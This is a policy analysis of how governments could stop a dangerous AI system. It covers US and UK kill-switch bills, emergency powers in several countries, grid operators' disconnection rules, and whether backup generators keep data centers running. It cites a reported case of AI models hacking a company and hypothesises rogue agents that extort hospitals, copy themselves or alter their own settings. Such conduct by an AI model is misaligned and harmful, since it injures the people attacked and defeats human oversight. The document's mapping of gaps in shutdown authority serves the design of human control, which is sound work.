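Federal electricity law offers little help in cutting off a data center's power. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants and transmission lines in a war or emergency, according to the law review article *The President and the Power Grid*. The department used it to keep a Michigan coal plant running after regulators had decided the grid did not need it. Section 215A, a newer part of the act, is more promising. If the president declares a grid security emergency, for example because of a cyberattack, the energy secretary can order emergency measures to protect the grid. These might include disconnecting a data center from which an AI system was attacking the grid, but the power would not help if the system were attacking banks. Texas also has a law for disconnecting large electricity users, but it was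 written for power shortages.

State governors may have the broadest authority. In a declared emergency, the governor of California can commandeer private property that the state needs for its response, but must pay reasonable value for it. Texas has a similar rule for disasters. Governors normally use such powers to obtain property they can use, such as a building for a shelter, so a data center's owner could object that the state wants to stop the machines, not use them. Local officials have a narrower option. Model building codes, which many states have adopted, allow a building official to disconnect utilities when there is an immediate danger to life or property. Those codes are about fires, gas leaks and unsafe structures, so a judge might not accept that they apply to a well-maintained building because its computers are harming a hospital 2,000 miles away.

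California's 2025 law on advanced AI may give the state early warning, but it does not empower the state to order a shutdown. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An earlier bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

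### Orders to developers or orders to buildings

Lawmakers in Washington and London proposed new powers with different targets in 2026. H.R. 9917, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), targets AI companies. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it in July with bipartisan support, after OpenAI models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face without anyone intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

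The British proposal targets data centers. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Its sponsors included Conservatives, a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and an independent. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated it with other amendments on June 16.

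| | H.R. 9917 | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of State, meaning a cabinet minister |
| Target | Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a covered AI system that they offer to others | Data centers, or AI systems in them |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred, such as loss of control or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to compromising a relevant network, with catastrophic risk |
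| Speed | No fixed deadline; the company must confirm compliance "as soon as practicable" | No fixed deadline; operators must install equipment and hold drills in advance |
| Challenge | Request for reconsideration within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | High Court, after ministers close premises or turn off systems themselves |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions | Criminal offense for breaking the rules on preparation |

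The American bill would fill a gap in the powers of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would administer it. The agency can already issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to private AI companies. The bill would require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. The government would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving hospitals and other users to an older version. A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and operating records so investigators could find out what had happened.

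In the Brown example, though, the secretary might have nobody to give the order to. The bill probably covers the original developer because of its size, but that developer cannot control the adapted agent. The mid-sized firm can control the agent but is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue from it. The colocation operator only rents out space. However, the bill requires the government to update its definitions every year, so officials could extend the bill to smaller companies later.

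A second gap concerns models that a developer uses only internally. The definition covers systems that a company offers to third parties and earns revenue from, so a lab's most capable unreleased model would seem to fall outside it, although that model might be the first to cause trouble.

The trigger is too late because officials must determine that an incident *has occurred*, which could rule out acting on a credible warning. It is also too loose. The definition of loss of control includes an AI system that alters its operating rules without authorization, and it sets no minimum level of harm, so an agent that edited its own settings to finish a routine task might qualify. The bill requires a proportionate response, so the secretary could not lawfully shut down a major service over something that small, but a company would still have plenty to dispute in court.

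The fines would deter some companies more than others. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a fine of $20 million a day would be ruinous. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and could more easily absorb the fine. The government would have to give notice and offer a hearing before fining anyone. If a company refused an order, the attorney general could sue, which would put the matter back before a judge. That case would be simpler than one under today's law because the government would only have to show that the company had violated the act.

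Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This is slightly unfair to H.R. 9917, which requires a working shutdown capability and an audit of whether the company obeyed. But these requirements cover only model shutdown, the third step of their ladder. If shutdown fails, the bill gives officials no new authority over the building, its network connections or its power supply.

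Under NC12, a minister could order a colocation operator to shut down a site even if the AI's developer was abroad or did not respond. Regulations would have to require operators to install the equipment needed to comply with such orders, provide a secure channel for government messages and hold regular emergency exercises. A site could reopen only after the incident had been reported and steps had been taken to prevent a recurrence. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order and try to arrange a debate in each house.

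The amendment would have allowed ministers to create the power through regulations, rather than creating it directly. It would have covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services, which would have left out a model still in training and probably a secret internal one. The power would also have applied only after a relevant British network had been compromised, so it would not have covered a system that was quietly copying itself or attacking only foreign targets from a British data center.

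Any remote shutdown system also gives attackers a target. A hacker who got into a government channel connected to every large data center could do enormous damage, though this risk does not support a claim nearly as strong as the headline of the Washington Examiner's opinion piece against the American bill, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Phoning a technician to turn off a breaker by hand would be slower but harder to hijack. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is unclear who would use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified.

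### Why the British government said no

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the proposal in the House of Lords, suggesting emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centers. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

On September 11, 2026, the UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, said the country "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson argued that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's assessment that the bill's supporters could still pursue the power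 in Parliament, but that it was unlikely to become law without government support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with the government that a British switch would offer little protection, because the most dangerous systems would come from the United States.

This is a good argument against relying on a British switch, but it is a weak reason not to have one. Britain hosts a small share of the world's AI compute, so it could not stop a system that was running mainly in Texas. But the spokesperson's answer was about blocking access to models, while NC12 was mostly about shutting down machines in Britain. If an agent were attacking hospitals from a data center near London, the power to shut that data center down could still help, even though other countries also had data centers. The government's reasoning would also be much less persuasive in the United States, which hosts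 most of the compute.

The same bill would still make medium and large third-party data centers manage security risks and report to Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to a minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). It would also let ministers give national security directions to regulated companies. Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would extend those directions to other providers of essential goods and services. One new type of direction could forbid an organization to use a particular supplier's products, or require it to disable them, if they created a national security risk. Ministers could skip consultation where national security required it. Such a direction could get a dangerous model out of British banks and power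 companies, but it is less clear that it could stop the model in the data center where it runs.

As a last resort, the British government could also use an existing law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It allows ministers to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or when war or terrorism threatens security. The regulations can allow officials to requisition, confiscate or destroy property. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers first have to be satisfied that existing law is not enough, and they did not use the act even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Shutting down a data center this way in a catastrophe would probably be lawful, but nobody would have installed equipment for the shutdown or practiced it beforehand.

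On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Even if they agree, each host government will need the power under its own law to enforce that principle on its territory.

### Singapore, the European Union and China

Singapore has a power that is broader than NC12 in some respects. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2018 lets a minister direct any person or organization to take measures against a threat to computers when essential services, national security or public safety are in serious and imminent danger. The minister can use the power before any damage has occurred, and it is not limited to AI companies above a certain size. A minister could presumably tell a data center operator to switch off servers that were attacking a hospital. The power would be harder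 to use against an AI system that was dangerous for some reason other than hacking, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill grew out of an outage in October 2023, when a cooling failure at an Equinix data center interrupted services at the banks DBS and Citibank, and about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions failed. In March 2024, the government announced plans for a law to make cloud services and data centers more resilient to technical faults, fires and cooling failures. The bill is meant to keep data centers running, but officials who regularly inspect a site and know its managers would also be better prepared to stop it.

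The European Union's AI Act mostly covers companies that put AI on the market. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This regulatory process is slow, and withdrawing a model from the European market may not stop its provider from running it in a European building. A separate cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers data centers and lets national authorities give them binding instructions. But it is designed to keep the data centers' own systems secure, and a data center could host a rogue agent without any fault in those systems.

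Member states remain largely responsible for handling emergencies, and some have very general police powers. Germany's largest cluster of data centers is in Frankfurt, in the state of Hesse, whose police law allows officers to take necessary measures against a concrete danger to public safety. Officers can direct those measures at whoever controls the object causing the danger, even if that person is not at fault, which avoids the American problem of finding a culprit. They can also seize the object if the danger is immediate. The owner can go to an administrative court, but an objection does not normally suspend an urgent police measure. The response must be proportionate, so police would have to consider cutting off one customer before closing the building.

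Chinese officials have the most explicit authority over networks and electricity. With the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, they can temporarily restrict network communications in an area to deal with a major security incident. The Emergency Response Law also lets the government handling an accident close premises and restrict the use of equipment. In a public security incident, it can control the supply of electricity and fuel to a specified area. An AI emergency would have to fit one of the law's categories, but local officials would have a lot of discretion in choosing one. A company can sue afterward, but the measure usually stays in force during the lawsuit. On paper, China's government can act on the last three steps of the Brown ladder without the AI developer's cooperation or a judge's permission.

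## Can a grid operator cut off a data center?

A grid operator can have a data center cut off when electricity runs short, and Texas makes large new sites install the equipment for this. But American grid rules do not let an operator disconnect a site for running a dangerous AI system. Under those rules, a site that is cut off only has to stop using grid power, so its computers may keep running on generators.

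### From the control room to the breaker

A grid operator keeps electricity supply and demand in balance across a region. It usually doesn't own the power lines; local utilities own them and serve the customers. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid for most of Texas. PJM Interconnection operates the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers.

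In a shortage, the grid operator tells a utility to reduce demand by a certain number of megawatts, or to have a particular large customer do so. The utility passes the order on to the customer. A data center can comply with this curtailment order by pausing work or switching to its own generators. If it does not comply, the utility can disconnect it by opening the circuit breakers (very large switches) at the substation that feeds the site. Utility staff can usually do this remotely within seconds, or send a technician to do it by hand.

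A hyperscale data center is easier to disconnect individually than a house because it normally takes power from high-voltage transmission lines through its own substation. A utility can therefore cut it off without affecting the neighbors. But the utility can't choose which computers inside lose grid power, so disconnecting a colocation building with 50 customers cuts grid power to all 50.

Cutting off several large sites at once can disturb the grid. On July 22, 2026, data centers using nearly 3.9 gigawatts unexpectedly switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the transmission network, according to PJM (2026). The sudden loss of demand affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid, although PJM managed it safely. A government that wanted to disconnect a whole cluster would probably need the grid operator to do it in stages.

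### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has the most explicit American law on cutting off data centers, which grew out of Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. Millions of households lost power during the storm and at least 246 people died, while some industrial sites kept their power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, usually called Senate Bill 6, in June 2025 to make large users share the burden in the next such emergency. The law sets out four ways to reduce a large site's demand.

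| Arrangement | Which sites | When it applies | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm load shed | Noncritical customers on high-voltage lines, connected after December 31, 2025 | ERCOT orders involuntary cuts | Let the utility curtail its supply |
| Backup order | New or expanded sites over 75 megawatts, with backup for at least half their demand | ERCOT has used almost all the help it can buy on the market | Run its generators or reduce demand |
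| Co-location conditions | New sites over 75 megawatts that share a connection with an existing power plant | Regulators decide case by case | Regulators decide case by case |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 megawatts | ERCOT expects an emergency and gives at least 24 hours' notice | Reduce demand until the emergency ends |

The requirement for shutoff equipment applies to firm load shed, the last resort in a shortage, when the operator has utilities cut off customers, whether they agree or not, to keep the whole grid from collapsing. The utility must have a plan for curtailing the site and must install any necessary equipment before the site connects. It must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible", but the law sets no minimum notice. Data center developers lobbied for 24 hours' notice and got it only in the voluntary program.

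The statute's provision on firm load shed refers to customers at transmission voltage and does not specify a size. The law firm Butler Snow's summary, *Texas Legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*, describes it the same way. But news reports, including one by Utility Dive, commonly apply the 75-megawatt threshold to firm load shed as well.

The threshold does matter for the rules on new connections. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, may lower it, but its March 2026 draft rules kept the threshold at 75 megawatts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026). At roughly 650 watts per AI "digital employee", a 74-megawatt site could run about 114,000 copies without coming under those rules.

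The cutoff date leaves a larger gap, because the equipment requirement does not cover sites that connected by the end of 2025, however large they are. The law also exempts industrial customers if a loss of power would endanger life on their own premises. A data center that runs hospital software would probably not qualify for this exemption, because the danger would be at the hospital.

### The wind farm case

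In July 2026, the commission applied the co-location provision to a 260-megawatt AI data center in the Texas Panhandle. The developer, Crusoe, planned it with Google beside Goodnight Wind, a 265.5-megawatt wind farm that opened in 2024. Crusoe later transferred the site to a company called Ensign. The data center and the wind farm would share one connection to the grid, and a meter there would record only the difference between the power they used and the power they produced. In April, the commission had approved a 265-megawatt data center behind the same connection.

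*PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the terms in Docket 59220. In a transmission emergency, the second data center must disconnect completely from the grid within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, without compensation. ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". If necessary, breakers will physically disconnect the site, Construction Dive reports. The terms also bind future owners, and the companies must apply for a review after three to five years.

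Crusoe, Ensign and the wind farm's owner objected that ERCOT was counting the same wind farm twice. The first data center already had to give up 265.5 megawatts in an emergency, which was all the wind farm could produce. The second brought the total to 525.5 megawatts. The companies argued that the law allowed the commission to make up for only the generation that the data centers had taken from the grid.

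An example shows why the commissioners disagreed. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 megawatts and both data centers are running at full power, using all 200 and taking another 325 from the grid. If only the first data center disconnects, the second still uses all 200 and another 60 from the grid, so other customers get none of the wind power. If both disconnect, the grid receives the full 200, just as it would if nobody had built the data centers. ERCOT also warned that under the companies' approach, developers could put very large data centers beside token power plants and protect most of the demand from curtailment. It had more than 233 gigawatts of large-load applications waiting.

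Crusoe argued that it needed at least an hour to shut down, because a 30-minute shutdown could cause hardware failures to spread through its servers and destroy unfinished work. The commission replied that ERCOT's operational needs "override any individualized concerns" about the hardware, according to Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co location test case*. The commissioners considered the possible damage a commercial risk that the developer had accepted in return for a faster connection.

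The company also argued that wind should be exempt, because nobody can turn it up on demand and the statute protects "dispatchable capacity". But the statute also lets the commission set other reasonable conditions, such as requiring a co-located customer to reduce its load. Ensign also complained that it was giving ERCOT a "massive, free ancillary service", a kind of grid support that operators usually pay for. The commission still barred the site from programs that pay customers to reduce demand.

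A regulatory commission decided that an emergency can justify shutting off an AI company's power even if this damages its machines. This is the most useful part of its decision for anyone who wants to stop an AI system. However, the commission was dealing with grid emergencies, which operators can measure. It would be much harder to establish that an AI system was out of control.

### Off the grid but still running

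The Texas order requires the data center to stop drawing grid power, but not to shut down its computers. Latitude Media notes that the site can comply either by slowing its computing or by switching to backup power. The wider campus is also getting 933 megawatts of gas turbines that have no connection to the grid.

The order may even encourage owners to prepare to run their data centers without the grid. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told reporters that this kind of project now needs enough backup to carry it off-grid "for a meaningful period of time", although he called this an untested assumption. If he is right, the order will make it easier to disconnect AI data centers from the grid, but disconnecting them will be less likely to shut them down.

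Federal officials have used data centers' ability to keep running on backup power. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, the Energy Department issued emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The orders let the grid operators ERCOT and PJM, and the Carolinas utility Duke Energy, direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation (Click2Houston, *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources*, 2026). The Texas order exempted generators that served critical needs, such as defense. Wittenberg's *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (2026) reports that the department gave grid reliability priority over air pollution rules.

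The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) dates both ERCOT's application and the order granting it to January 24, so the federal government can intervene in a data center's power supply within a day when a grid operator asks for help. The order lasted only until January 27, and the department granted a request for rehearing on February 4. ERCOT could use the order only as a last resort, just before or during the most serious level of energy emergency. The order was meant to free electricity for other customers while the data centers kept working, but in an AI emergency officials would want the data centers to stop.

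### Divided authority outside Texas

Texas could write its own rules because the ERCOT grid lies almost entirely within the state and is mostly outside federal regulation. In most of the country, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while the states regulate sales to customers such as data centers.

In June 2026, FERC told regional grid operators to write their own policies for connecting large loads instead of adopting the national rule the Energy Department wanted, according to Goldberg (2026), in *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies*. One of those operators, PJM, then proposed to let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to take the first power cuts during shortages. FERC accepted two small parts of the plan and rejected the rest, according to Marcellus Drilling News'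 *Strike Two* (2026).

In its October 9 decision, FERC objected that PJM's plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM can still have utilities cut off customers to prevent a grid collapse, but it did not get a rule for cutting off these data centers first.

Some data centers may accept interruptions voluntarily. FERC has required PJM to offer an interim "non-firm" service to data centers that share a site with a power plant. These data centers can connect before the necessary grid upgrades are complete if they accept that PJM may interrupt their supply, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. The rules are still changing, and PJM and other operators filed new proposals on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load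 interconnection reforms at FERC*).

In an AI emergency in Virginia or Ohio, federal officials could not count on FERC to get a data center disconnected. They would probably need help from the state government and the local utility, or a court order.

### Could an operator act because of what an AI system is doing?

Suppose an AI agent in a new 200-megawatt Texas data center is extorting money from hospitals on a day when electricity is plentiful. ERCOT can contact the utility, and the utility can open the breakers, but Senate Bill 6 gives them no legal ground to do it because firm load shed is for shortages. ERCOT could not easily pretend there was a shortage, since it continuously publishes data on its reserves.

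The operator would have a much stronger case if the AI system were endangering the grid. AI data centers can change their power use very quickly, and a system that controlled a large site could in principle destabilize the network by raising and lowering the site's demand by hundreds of megawatts. Under Texas rules from July 2026, ERCOT can order a large site off the grid if it judges that keeping the site running poses an imminent risk to reliability. According to an engineering firm quoted in Utility Dive, ERCOT can keep the site disconnected until the customer demonstrates compliance.

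This power would suit an AI emergency better than load shedding does, because it targets one site and can last as long as the problem does. But courts may strike it down. Data centers and other large users argue that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers, and E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that lawsuits could follow. Even if the rule is upheld, it covers only threats to the grid, as does the federal power over grid security emergencies.

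Someone outside the electricity system, such as a judge or governor, could supply the missing authority. If that person validly ordered a utility to disconnect a site, the equipment required by Senate Bill 6 would make the order easier to carry out. Colgan and colleagues doubt that American officials can currently do this both quickly and lawfully. A legislature could solve much of the problem by naming an official who may order a disconnection in an AI emergency and protecting the utility from lawsuits if it obeys.

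Quebec already makes electricity supply depend on what computers are doing. Hydro-Québec, the government-owned utility, has a separate tariff for cryptocurrency mining and similar blockchain uses of at least 50 kilowatts. It can make these customers cut demand to 5 percent of their recent peak on two hours' notice. The utility can do this for up to 300 hours a year, or twelve and a half days, which is ample for winter peaks but might not be enough to contain a dangerous AI system.

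In June 2021, officials in China's Sichuan province named 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines, ordered them to close within two days and told power companies to stop supplying any mines they found. This is a close precedent for cutting off a data center's electricity because of the computing it does.

Both governments had an easier task than they would have with AI, because a cryptocurrency mine usually does only one kind of work. A cloud data center may run programs for thousands of customers, so a utility would have to rely on the data center's own records or another agency's investigation to learn which program was dangerous.

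### Safety conditions on grid connection

A 2026 proposal from the AI safety community would have governments collect some of this information before a site connects to the grid. A company requesting a very large connection would have to disclose whether it planned to train or run advanced models there, who its main customers were, and how to shut the site down in an emergency. An AI safety or cybersecurity agency would check the company's answers, and grid operators would not have to judge whether a model was safe.

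A company that failed the check might have to wait longer for power, lose permission to expand, or lose protection from curtailment. Once the site was running, its operator would have to report important changes, such as a new class of model or more backup power. It would also have to say which work could safely stop and which supported hospitals or other essential services.

Regulators already attach conditions to electricity connections. New buildings often get permanent power only after an inspector has approved the wiring. Ireland requires new data centers to provide new renewable and dispatchable generation. Texas's draft rules would make applicants disclose their permits, backup fuel and how quickly their generators can reach full output. Greenberg Traurig's summary of the rules lists nothing about what the computers will be used for. In August 2026, Governor Abbott ordered an audit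 of all data centers waiting to connect, including their funding and who controls them. ERCOT postponed the next phase of its connection process until the audit was complete. An audit like this could easily include questions about AI.

The proposal's main strength is that it applies while a developer is waiting for power and has a good reason to cooperate. Crusoe and Ensign fought the 30-minute rule, but the commission could insist on it because both wanted a connection. Once a site is running and its customers depend on it, a regulator has less to offer and a shutdown would be more disruptive.

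One objection is that energy regulators have little expertise in AI and may have no legal authority to ask about it. Having another agency do the safety checks would address the lack of expertise but not the lack of authority. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan partly on jurisdictional grounds, even though managing a shortage is ordinary work for a grid operator, so safety conditions would probably need new legislation.

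Evasion is a more serious problem. A developer could build its own power plant, divide its machines among sites below the threshold, move to another country or describe its AI work as ordinary cloud computing. Strict conditions would give developers another reason to avoid the grid. To limit evasion, the proposal would also regulate large private power plants. Governments could do this through the pollution permits that gas turbines often need, but that would turn a fairly simple condition on grid connection into a much larger system of regulation.

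The conditions could also delay useful projects, and governments could abuse customer lists for surveillance or to favor domestic companies. Lawmakers might weaken the rules with high thresholds, vague categories and exemptions for established firms. Rules for new connections, like Senate Bill 6, would not cover most existing sites unless those sites expanded.

Disclosure seems worth requiring even if the rest of the proposal fails. In an emergency, officials acting under any law would need to know whom to call and whether a hospital network ran on the same site. Withholding power from companies that fail a safety check is harder to justify while experts still disagree about what the check should measure.

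## Would a data center stop running if its grid power were cut?

Most data centers would keep running. Batteries carry the servers for the first seconds, and then diesel generators take over, typically with enough fuel on site for a day or two. Some new AI data halls have no such backup and would stop immediately. A few of the largest AI sites already generate much of their own electricity from natural gas, so cutting their grid power might have little effect. To shut down most data centers, a government would have to cut off fuel as well as grid power.

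### The first few minutes

When the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) moves the servers onto batteries within milliseconds. The batteries usually last only a few minutes. If grid power does not return within seconds, the control system starts the generators, which need about ten seconds to reach full speed. Switches then connect the building's equipment to the generators in stages, because taking on the full load at once could stall the engines. Within about a minute, most of the site is running on diesel.

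NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a 2025 review by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three common designs for backup power. Some sites have large battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts. Others have units of only 3 or 4 kilowatts in the server racks, so a 100-megawatt site could contain tens of thousands of them. In the third design, a spinning flywheel generates electricity until a diesel engine takes over. All three work automatically, so staff would not have to do anything to keep a site running if a utility cut it off.

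Cooling also has to restart, and this may be the weakest part of the sequence for AI. Large chillers can need several minutes to restart after an interruption, so operators often put the pumps on batteries and keep tanks of cold water. An AI hall has less time to spare than an ordinary one. The racks in Microsoft's newest AI data centers use about 140 kilowatts each, roughly as much as 140 households. If coolant stopped flowing through racks like these, the chips could overheat and shut down within about a minute.

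### AI halls without generators

Microsoft has left out most of this backup at one of its most important AI sites, the Fairwater data center near Atlanta, which it built for very large clusters of Nvidia chips. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company chose a place with highly reliable grid power so that it could do without on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power lines for the AI chips. It expects to have power 99.99 percent of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outages a year.

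Cutting grid power to this Microsoft data center would probably stop its AI chips almost immediately. The site has some energy storage, but Microsoft describes it as a way to smooth out sudden changes in power use. The company's statement covers only the AI chips, so the data storage and network equipment may still have backup power. Even if all the equipment lost power, the model weights would remain on the disks, and a dedicated fiber network links the site to Microsoft's other AI data centers.

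Developers can accept this risk because they regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, and can resume training from them after an outage. An outage during inference cuts off customers, which Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, gives as a reason AI companies will run training on less reliable power. The sites that are easiest to stop by cutting power may therefore be mainly training sites, while a system already doing harm is more likely to be running on well-protected inference servers. The division is not strict, though, since Microsoft designed Fairwater to handle several kinds of AI work.

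Fairwater is one company's design, and other AI halls may have generators. A government would need to know what backup power each site has before deciding whether cutting its grid supply would be enough to shut it down.

### What happened in northern Virginia

The July 2026 disturbance in northern Virginia accidentally tested how data centers react to trouble on the grid. At 7:56 a.m., a wire pulled loose from a 230-kilovolt line owned by the utility Dominion Energy, apparently because a connection with badly tightened bolts had overheated. Protective equipment isolated the fault within about a twentieth of a second, as it should have. The line's automatic controls then tried several times to reconnect it.

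*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by PJM and Dominion, reports that data centers disconnected from the grid in two waves. The first had removed 2,970 megawatts of load by 24 seconds after the line first opened. Voltage rose because less power was flowing, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts and Dominion at 3,869. Both are a little less than the sum of the two waves, perhaps because some equipment had already returned to the grid. Some accounts, including *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), give roughly 3,000 megawatts, which is close to the first wave alone.

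PJM's total demand fell by almost 4 percent in about a minute. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, rose to 60.092. Operators reduced power plant output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's rules allow. Customers moved their load back to the grid within half an hour. Ting Labs, which runs a network of 1.4 million electrical sensors, found that the sharpest effects lasted about two minutes.

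The two clusters involved, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, together draw at most about 6,400 megawatts, so load equal to roughly 60 percent of that maximum disconnected automatically in a minute and a half. Deliberately cutting grid power would trigger the same response. A grid operator can see that the load has gone, but not whether the servers are still working.

Two earlier events in the same area were less than half as large. On July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused six faults in 82 seconds as a power line kept trying to reconnect. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centers disconnected, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. NERC interviewed the owners and found that many sites had a control that counts disturbances. Typically, after three disturbances in a minute, the site switches to backup power and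 stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours. On February 17, 2025, about 1,500 megawatts of demand again dropped off suddenly.

These events are good evidence that backup systems start, but weak evidence of how long they can run. They also show why a government should disconnect a whole cluster in stages. Power plants can't reduce their output instantly, and Blunt and Hiller note that an oversupply of electricity can make plants fail and cause blackouts.

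Disconnecting one large AI site should be safe on a grid as big as PJM's, which has twice absorbed a sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts without serious trouble. Disconnecting both Virginia clusters at once would be a much larger loss than any it has experienced. PJM could perhaps disconnect them in five steps of about 1,300 megawatts. If the grid took ten minutes to rebalance after each step, the process would take less than an hour. The July event suggests that the first disconnections could raise the voltage enough to make some nearby data centers switch to generators before their scheduled step.

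Smaller grids are less able to absorb a sudden drop in demand. Owens, an energy analyst, reports that Irish data centers' demand on the grid fell by 387 megawatts in May 2025 after a transmission fault. That is a tenth of the Virginia figure, but it was a larger share of the grid's total demand.

### NERC's alert

In May 2026, before the largest of these events, NERC issued a Level 3 alert about data centers and other "computational loads". Level 3 is its most serious kind of alert, and this was only the third it had ever issued. The draft in NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) asks grid companies to take seven actions, including studying every year how much computing load could disappear at once, installing equipment that records what happens during faults, and setting up direct communication with data centers.

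Grid companies had to report on their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for ignoring the recommendations. The alert did not go to data center operators, because NERC does not yet regulate them. In July, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards for them by December 31, 2026. PJM says rules requiring data centers to stay connected through brief voltage and frequency disturbances should follow in 2027.

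NERC designed all this to prevent blackouts, but some of it would also help a government stop an AI system. The alert asks planners to find out what generators each site has and whether the site does AI training, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing. NERC's draft registration rules would require the owners and operators of sites of 50 megawatts or more with a high-voltage connection to register. Officials would then know whom to call and whether cutting the grid supply was likely to work, but not which models were running at the site.

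### How long the diesel lasts

BDCP's *Diesel Generators at Data Centers* estimates that American data centers had 55 gigawatts of diesel backup capacity in 2024, more than twice their average power use that year. By the end of 2025, Virginia had issued permits for over 10,500 generators at data centers. Their combined capacity is 27 gigawatts, more than the highest demand ever recorded in Dominion's part of the grid, 25.2 gigawatts.

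Fuel limits how long backup generators can run. According to Caterpillar's *3516C Diesel Generator Sets* (2025), a 2,250-kilowatt generator burns 156.2 gallons an hour at full load, or about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a site using 100 megawatts would burn about 7,000 gallons an hour, or 168,000 a day. The real figure would be somewhat higher because sites install spare generators and run them below full power, where they are less efficient. At half load, the Caterpillar generator needs 14 percent more fuel per kilowatt-hour.

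Estimates of how much fuel sites keep vary widely. BeBeez's *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (2025) gives 24 to 48 hours as typical, while Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* puts the upper end at 96 hours. An analyst quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace—and Problematic* says some companies in Texas are considering 50 to 100 hours because they expect more curtailment.

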